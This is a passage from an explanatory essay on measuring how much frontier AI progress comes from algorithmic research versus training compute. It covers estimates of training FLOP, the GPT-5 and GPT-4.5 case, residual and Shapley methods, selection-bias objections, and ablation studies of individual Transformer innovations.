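Outside estimates can also be too high. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described this as contrary to the industry's intuition in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov instead assumed half as much hardware and 16-bit rather than 8-bit training, which together cut the estimate by a factor of about four. Nesov also noted that McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have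 used more.

This should lower confidence in any guess about Sol's compute. A model near the frontier in 2026 could have used a tenth as much compute as Astra, or less.

### How GPT-5 beat a model with more training compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-documented case of a flagship model improving on its predecessor with a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training.

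Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made extra post-training much more valuable. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training was a small part of the total. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the new methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

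OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, which would presumably have produced an even better model. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, as well as specially designed data and tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which from its perspective was "a big disaster".

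A much larger pre-training run was not a realistic alternative either. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that continuing the old trend would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to run ChatGPT and do experiments.

Figures on pre-training loss fit this account. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, lists these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on an index called AECI:

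| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly had the best pre-training of the four, but it scored below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss but scored 15.5 points apart. The table doesn't include GPT-5, but it shows that OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training before GPT-5 came out.

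If GPT-5 did use less training compute than GPT-4.5, the formula for causal share gives research more than 100% of the credit. Suppose GPT-5 used half as much compute but performed as well as the old recipe would have with four times GPT-4.5's compute. The gain from the recipe is then 8x, and research's share is log 8 / log 4, or 150%. A share above 100% is valid here because the new recipe had to make up for the smaller compute budget as well as produce the whole improvement.

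Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI concludes that the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The research that let OpenAI shrink the final run therefore used a lot of compute itself.

Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would go back to using more compute than GPT-4.5, and on current estimates it was right. Josh You also predicted that nobody would do a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Astra is too close to that threshold to say whether his prediction has already failed.

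### What the final run leaves out

An accurate figure for training compute can still leave out much of the compute that went into a model. It can also include operations that did little for the model's capabilities.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of the run to estimate. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that it added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model, and a later estimate was that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for Astra, and it's unclear whether the 100,000 GPUs did both stages or only pre-training. This also affects the hardware method, because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating attempts, which keeps the chips less busy than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning.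 If a third of Astra's 90 days went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the central estimate falls from 6.8 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers may also use other models during training. According to Axios, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. Running those supervisors takes compute that the usual formulas don't cover. Larger models may also have generated training data for smaller ones, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Counting all of it toward one smaller model seems excessive if the developer would have trained the larger model anyway and used it for several others. But leaving it out makes the smaller model look more efficient than it was to develop, as with DistilBERT, and there is no agreed way to divide the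 compute between models.

Brockman also told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". If he meant compute within the training run, part of Astra's total went into making the model behave better, and comparing the whole total with gains in capability overstates how much compute those gains took. Anthropic has been more specific. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes data on how the company allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July. A comparable number from OpenAI would make Brockman's remark easier to interpret.

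Experiments are by far the largest omission, at least for OpenAI, since final runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion the company spent on research and development compute in 2024. The $5 billion figure comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last few months of the year.

Total compute has grown enormously since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers use for all purposes, including serving customers. It measures compute in Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second.

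| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure was 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, and its compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. This trend is the best supported because OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, in units of electrical power. Its research and development compute grew more slowly than the total because a rising share went to customers. Research and development accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Applying those shares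 to the year-end totals suggests that research and development compute roughly tripled during 2025.

Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 255,000 H100s, or 15% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. If half of that total was for research and development and the training run lasted 90 days, the run used about 7% of a year's research and development compute, and less if the total kept growing in 2026. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that a final training run is a small part of research and development compute even when it is the company's largest so far.

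### Whether experiments count as research or as compute

Suppose a team at OpenAI uses 10,000 chips for a month to test whether its idea for a better data filter works at scale. The filter works and is used in the next model. Under the accounting used so far, all the credit for the gain goes to research, because the final training run is no larger than before. But a team with the same idea and only 100 chips might never have learned that the filter works.

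The main argument for calling the experiment research is that it produces knowledge other people can use. A competitor that hears the filter works can skip the experiment. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier should therefore be able to spend a larger share of their research and development compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this, but its share drops to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share was barely above OpenAI's. With only three companies, it is hard to say how much experimentation a follower can avoid.

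For forecasting, it makes more sense to count experiments as compute, because a shortage of chips would limit them too. A forecaster who credited all past gains from experiments to research would wrongly expect those gains to continue at the old rate during a shortage.

The credit for research can also be split between researchers' labour and the compute used for experiments. One proposal, from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, treats research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. The exponents come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, and are best treated as an example. If labour and research compute have grown by the same factor, experiments get 45% of the credit for research. In the toy example, research had 46% of the total credit, so experiments get 21% and labour gets 25%. Adding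 the 54% for the larger final run brings compute's share to 75%.

Compute gets even more of the credit if chips have multiplied faster than researchers. With three times the research compute and twice the labour, experiments would get 56% of the credit for research instead of 45%. The labour term could include work done by AI systems, which also runs on chips, so people may not deserve all the credit for labour.

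## Estimating the share due to research from public data

An outsider who has estimates of capability and training compute can try to find the contribution of research by estimating how much of a gain the extra compute would have produced by itself, then crediting the rest to software progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the Solow residual, which economists use to measure technology and which is named after the economist Robert Solow. If an economy grows by 3% in a year, and growth in capital and labour explains 2 percentage points, economists credit the remaining point to technology.

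A residual includes every error in the other figures and every unmeasured cause. Suppose that, in the toy example, the compute budget grew tenfold but an outsider believes it grew fivefold. The new recipe contributes 2x, but the outsider calculates 4x, which doubles research's share of the credit from 23% to 46%. The residual also grows if the new model uses longer reasoning on each test question, or if its developer trained it with the tests in mind. It also includes better data and innovations that work better at larger scale, so a large residual doesn't necessarily mean that researchers kept finding better algorithms.

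### Two ways to calculate the residual

One method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score. The analyst finds the first model to reach the score and each later model that did so with a new low in compute, then fits a line through these points. If the record falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, software progress is 10x a year.

This method requires no theory of how compute turns into capability, but each line is usually based on a handful of models, so chance differences in release dates can largely determine the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, software would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year. More likely, xAI had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods.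 Errors in the compute estimates also distort the result, because an estimate that is far too low sets a false record for the least compute used, while one that is far too high usually excludes the model from the line.

Record lows measure catch-up, or how quickly developers make an existing capability cheaper. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers already know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

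The other method fits an equation to many models at once, predicting each model's capability from its compute, its release date and sometimes its developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple version:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, the slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The paper's central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about 6 a year. This result depends heavily on the slope, because a lower estimate of k means attributing more of the past improvement to software.

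### The 2024 estimate and Shapley values

For a long time the standard figure came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well the models predicted standard samples of text. Their equation relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

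L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(ct))^β

Here t is time in years. The terms e^(at) and e^(ct) make each parameter and each token count for more as methods improve. A, B and the exponents are constants that the fit determines.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of this equation. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated a total gain from algorithms of 22,000x, while compute budgets grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined gain. However, the dataset contains no direct example of a gain close to 22,000x.

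Ho and colleagues also compared particular pairs of models, using Shapley values to divide the improvement among the contributing factors. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to share a joint payoff fairly. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In the toy example, the recipe adds 15 or 3, depending on the order, for an average of 9, and the budget adds 4 or 16, for an average of 10. The recipe therefore gets 9/19 of the credit, or 47%, close to the 46% on the logarithmic scale.

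Ho and colleagues had four factors (more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data), which can come in 24 orders. These are some of their results, with the two kinds of scaling added together and the two kinds of efficiency added together:

| Older model | Newer model | Scale | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
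| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Over all the pairs, scale accounts for roughly 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. Shapley values solve the ordering problem, but any mistake in the fitted equation still affects them. These percentages are shares of the improvement in text prediction, so they are not directly comparable with the 42%, which is a share of effective compute.

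Ho and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data, and it can't give reliable estimates for short periods or single innovations. It also covers only pre-training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the post-training methods behind models like Astra.

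### Later estimates came out higher

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tracks the lowest compute used to reach each of several score levels among models from 2023 to 2025. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and fitted a separate line for each level. The median line showed compute falling by a factor of 16 a year. An average that weighted the levels by Scher's own judgement gave a factor of about 60.

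That gap comes entirely from how Scher combined the lines, one of which showed progress of about 30,000x a year. Scher was also cautious about the headline figure and, after allowing for other research, expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Some increase over the 2024 estimate is reasonable, because Scher's data include gains from post-training and cover the arrival of reasoning models.

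*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, again with Anson Ho as lead author, tried both methods. The record-low method gave estimates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and the team considered it quite unreliable. The team preferred the estimate of 6x a year, which came from the equation with slope k. It found k by comparing models of different sizes within three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Models in one family share a training recipe, so differences in recipe can't distort the slope.

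The slope depends on just 12 models, which weakens the estimate. The first two families give 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the team couldn't explain why. With the uncertainty from all three families combined, the answer could be anywhere from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

A few comparisons avoid some of these problems and give lower estimates. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU test with the same training compute, which implies progress of 2–5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Tadepalli cites a study in which the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with open-weight models fell by about 3.2x a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

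None of these is a clean measure of progress at the frontier. GPT-2's loss is now very easy to match, and prices reflect the cost of running models more than the cost of training them. Still, they are reasons to doubt that software has improved by 60x a year in general.

### The objection that developers choose their compute

Equations like the 2024 one assume that software improves smoothly with the date, which implies that every developer has equally good methods at any given moment. This is clearly false, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that it could badly distort the results. Developers learn how good their methods are from small experiments, then decide how much compute and data to use. Compute therefore tends to vary with the quality of the methods, which the analyst can't see.

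The error could go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the equation attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimates software progress. But a developer with better methods might not need a large run to beat its rivals, while a weaker developer has to make up the difference with compute. In that case, the equation underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates software progress. The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 fits this second pattern.

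Whitfill has some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, the exponent β, which describes how much extra data helps, is about 0.37. In Ho and colleagues' equation, it is about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too high. The rate is logarithmic, so if the same correction applied to the whole estimate, 2.7x a year would become about 1.1x, which is hardly any progress.

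Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponent and attributed it to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also simulated data with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The equation gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between data size and the hidden quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on Whitfill's assumptions, but they show that even a moderate correlation can change the estimate a lot.

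Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. Ho still thought that software was improving severalfold each year, partly because different approaches supported that conclusion. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the approaches use data on released models, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on such data.

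A better reply is to find the slope within a single family of models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. On the paper's data, an ordinary regression on compute and date puts software progress at 20x a year, compared with 6x using the slopes from the Llama families. The regression seems to overstate software's contribution, as Whitfill suspected, but its logarithmic rate is only about 1.7 times as high, not nine times. Because the 6x estimate is based on so few models, this is suggestive at best. Whitfill proposes running experiments, or finding an event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

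### From a yearly rate to a share

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010. With compute growing 5x a year and software improving g times a year, the formula for causal share becomes

share = ln(g) / (ln(5) + ln(g))

| Software progress per year | Where the figure comes from | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 2024 estimate with Whitfill's first-pass correction | 6% |
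| 2x | Low end of Anson Ho's range, February 2026 | 30% |
| 2.7x | 2024 estimate | 38% |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 53% |
| 10x | Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 59% |
| 16x | Scher's median | 63% |
| 50x | High end of Anson Ho's range, February 2026 | 71% |
| 60x | Scher's weighted average | 72% |

Ho gave an 80% probability to the range from 2x to 50x, which was intended to cover post-training as well. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, but the share varies only from 30% to 71% because it is calculated from logarithms. The share is therefore still hard to estimate, but a little less so than the rate. Eli Lifland, in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, does the same calculation with 6.3x a year for software and 4.5x for compute and gets 55%. Lifland also records an informal estimate from Ho of about 50%. *The Closing Window* (2026),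 a paper on whether governments will remain able to restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates of software progress from 3x to 60x a year, equivalent to shares of 41% to 72%.

"About half, give or take 20 points" fairly summarizes what forecasters believe about the field as a whole, but calling it a measurement would be an overstatement. Ho doubted that algorithms alone could account for the best guess of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs don't look that different.

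Software's share also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute growth slowed to 2x a year while software kept improving 10x a year, software's share would rise from 59% to 77%. A developer could therefore truthfully report that research accounted for a larger share of its progress in a year when progress had slowed.

### Separating shared progress from a developer's own methods

Software progress for the field includes everything that developers learned from each other and from published papers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to separate this shared progress from the methods of particular companies. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They fitted the equation

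ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, used because scores can't go above 100%. The fitted value of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term covers improvements shared by all developers across the three periods. The developer term is what a company's models have in common after allowing for compute and date, and the model term is whatever remains.

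Dividing a term by β and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a factor of compute. The period term for the last period is 0.692, so shared progress was 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5x. Matching a given score therefore took about 7.5 times as much compute in the first period, which ended in September 2023, as in the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5x a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

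The middle period's term is 0.702, which means all the shared progress had happened by then. For the 122 models from major developers, shared progress was only about 2.2x, and the margin of error includes no progress.

Mertens and colleagues found larger differences between developers. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently, and the largest gap was 61x. The researchers say good datasets and teacher models may contribute to the "secret sauce" behind these differences, so some of the advantage may come from compute used on other models. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do.

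OpenAI's developer term is 0.805, equivalent to about 10x, but its standard error is 0.692, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2x to 550x. The study provides strong evidence that some companies have better methods than others, but not that OpenAI is one of the companies with better methods.

Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for date and compute, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th from the same major developer. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning could explain this variation.

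### How far the finding about scale reaches

The paper's best-known result is that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but scale can matter much less elsewhere. In a Shapley analysis of all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and the model term accounts for 47%. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company methods contributing about equally.

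The frontier result compares the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Scale accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These percentages are shares of a model's entire score, not of its gain over a predecessor. The published coefficients imply that the starting point is a tiny model trained with around 10^18 FLOP, and scale accounts for most of almost any modern model's advantage over that baseline.

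The size of GPT-4.5's training run is a bigger problem. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for closed models, and their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. That is at least eight times the compute implied by Epoch AI's hardware estimates. It is also about four times Epoch AI's figure for Astra, although OpenAI says Astra's run was larger than GPT-4.5's. The table breaks down the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 using the published figure and using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is near the middle of the range implied by the hardware. The second column keeps the paper's other coefficients unchanged.

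| Contribution to the gain (log-odds) | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^27 FLOP | GPT-4.5 at 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

With the published figure, scale explains more than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 looks remarkably inefficient. Using the lower figure reduces scale's share of the gain to about 80% and its share of GPT-4.5's entire score from 88% to about 78%, so the apparent shift towards compute since Llama 2 almost disappears.

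Mertens and colleagues checked their result by leaving out the closed models with estimated figures. The best remaining model in the last period was DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure matches a calculation that counts all of the model's parameters instead of only those it uses for each token, which overstates its compute 18-fold. Correcting this, again with the other coefficients unchanged, cuts the contribution of scale from 1.5 to 0.5 out of a total gain of 1.8, or little more than a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. A full reanalysis would correct every model of this type and might change β as well, but the 80–90% figure seems to depend heavily on GPT-4.5, an unusually large OpenAI model.

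The study's data also end in March 2025, just before the period that matters most for Astra. The study excludes ten reasoning models because the team had no figures for the compute those models use when answering. Including them lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, although scale remained the largest factor. The compute figures also omit reinforcement learning, which OpenAI partly credits for Astra.

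Relying mainly on one test is a smaller concern, because Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. On those problems, scale's share at the frontier was about 75%. Shared progress rose to 11x and the spread within developers rose to 186x, perhaps because some companies had trained specifically for mathematics.

### What happens when the method meets a single model

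The obvious next step is to calculate a residual for Astra. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit of ln(compute), so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. On Epoch AI's September scores, Astra's 4-point gain over Sol is equivalent to e^(4/6.5), or about 1.85 times the effective compute. Dividing by the growth in training compute leaves the part due to software. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for Astra, and three guesses for Sol, the results are:

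| Sol's training compute (FLOP) | Growth in compute | Software gain | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^26 | 1.2x | 1.6x | 74% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.9x | 1.0x | About zero |
| 1 × 10^26 | 9.4x | 0.2x | Below zero |

Taken literally, the last row means that OpenAI's methods became five times less efficient in eight weeks, which is hard to believe. It is much more likely that Sol used more compute than the figure used here, that a slope fitted largely to older models no longer holds, or that the ECI doesn't measure much of what Astra does better. The calculation can't show which of these explanations is correct, and a more plausible result, such as 74%, would be no more reliable.

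Eight weeks is also too short for the method. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year, software should improve by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. At 2x a year the factor is 1.1, and at 50x it is 1.8. If the estimated ratio of the two models' training compute were off by a factor of two, the error would be larger than any of these improvements.

A developer's average efficiency doesn't help much either. If the 41x spread within companies follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two models picked at random from the same company would typically differ in efficiency by a factor of about 8, even after allowing for their dates. OpenAI could be highly efficient on average and still have released a model whose performance came almost entirely from its size, or the reverse. The field's average makes it plausible that research contributed a good deal to Astra, but the same is true of any frontier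 model released in 2026, whether or not its developer claimed this.

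## Testing individual innovations by experiment

An outsider can measure the effect of a particular innovation by comparing models trained with and without it, rather than inferring the effect of research from finished models. Developers seldom publish such tests. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) had language models read 40 technical reports on open-weight models. The language models found a controlled test for only 19 of the 73 innovations presented as new.

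### How to run an ablation

To measure the compute-equivalent gain of one component:

1. Fix a baseline, meaning a complete recipe with its data, model size and compute.
2. Revert the component to the older version it replaced, and leave everything else alone.
3. Retune the settings that the change may have upset, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.
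4. Pick a loss that both versions can reach, and measure how much compute each needs to get there.
5. Repeat with different random seeds and at several scales.

Retuning is easy to neglect, and it can affect results more than the innovation being tested. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) made 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, choosing learning rates separately for each design. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Transformer tuned this way scored 2.5 points higher, averaged over ten benchmarks, than Nvidia's version with the same data and training budget. The innovation, Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens, added only 0.8 points on a similar average. If Allen-Zhu had compared a Canon model with Nvidia's baseline, Canon layers would have seemed to add about 3 points, mostly because of the tuning.

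Random variation can also look like a gain. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter baseline three times with different random seeds, and its average score on 12 tests ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%. They then tried 19 published changes to the Transformer. Six seemed to help, but only two held up after the team corrected for making 19 comparisons. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters, on all three attempts. The team used the same settings throughout, so some of the other changes might have helped if the settings had been retuned. Still, published improvements evidently often fail to carry over to a different training setup.

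Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor guide to capability. One change, sigmoid attention, raised the loss by just 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 points.

Small experiments can miss real gains too. When Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, noise mostly hid the benefit of Canon layers. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, models with Canon layers reached the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.4x in token efficiency.

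### Many small gains

The 2024 estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient in about a decade prompted Gundlach and colleagues to look for the innovations responsible. They ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/2,000 the size of Allen-Zhu's largest models, and tried three learning rates for each change.

| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
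| Normalisation (rescaling of signals inside the network) | Before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Position encoding (how the model tracks word order) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Activation function (a simple function applied throughout the network) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09x |
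| Learning-rate schedule | Several older and newer versions | Under 1.05x |

None of these reaches 2x. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing an innovation report significantly larger gains than later papers that retest it. A developer's count of its own breakthroughs may well have the same bias.

The whole move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9x gain at this scale. For changes that are hard to test on tiny models, the team used other people's results: about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these gains together gives about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

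### Why separate credits can exceed the whole

The 7.9x figure comes from a direct comparison and is well below 21.7x, the product of the separate gains. To test how the smaller changes interact, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four components reverted at once: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule.

| Comparison | Separate gains multiplied | Gain measured together | Separate credits as a share of the whole (log scale) |
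|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55x | 1.33x | 444% |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7x | 7.9x | 149% |

If a different team had worked on each of the four components, the gains measured in their separate ablations would combine to more than four times the actual improvement. Almost all of the excess in the second row comes from these four changes, since the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is about 6x by either count.

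The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from lines fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues instead read the gain from individual training curves, they got 2.7x. The separate credits then add up to 128% of the whole, so they still overlap, but much less than under the 1.33x estimate.

Their explanation is that modern components suit each other. They compare reverting one component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. In the extreme case, two methods give a 2x gain only when used together. Removing either one loses the full 2x, so the team behind each method can claim 2x, and the total seems to be 4x.

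Methods that do the same job cause the opposite problem. Adding either one to the old recipe gives 2x, but removing either one from the new recipe makes no difference, because the other is still there. Allen-Zhu found a similar case. Gated DeltaNet, an elaborate alternative to the Transformer, beat a simpler design at every size tested, but the two performed about equally well once both had Canon layers. Gated DeltaNet's extra machinery may mostly have supplied the local mixing that Canon layers provide with less computation, so how much credit it deserves depends on whether the baseline has Canon layers.

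Shapley values would make the credits add up to the total improvement, but calculating them exactly requires a result for every combination of old and new components. Four components make 16 combinations, and 20 make about a million. A developer that changed 20 things between two flagship models could not calculate the exact shares by experiment, even with all its records.

### Gains that grow with scale

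Gundlach and colleagues next trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted this equation to each family:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

L is loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gets more out of each increase in compute. Solving for the compute at which the two reach the same loss gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to

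C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times as large. The team found that the gain rises from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a lower loss. The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the combined gain from the four smaller changes hardly depends on scale.

The other scale-dependent change is a better way to divide compute between parameters and data. A 2020 study of scaling recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. The 2022 study that introduced the model Chinchilla found that developers should have been adding much more data. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule gives 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data, while the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for the 2022 rule gives about 8 times the parameters and 12.5 times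 the data. They calculated the gain from the published formulas rather than by training models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that the two rules perform about equally at 10^20 FLOP and that the newer rule has an advantage of 10x or more at the frontier.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360x:

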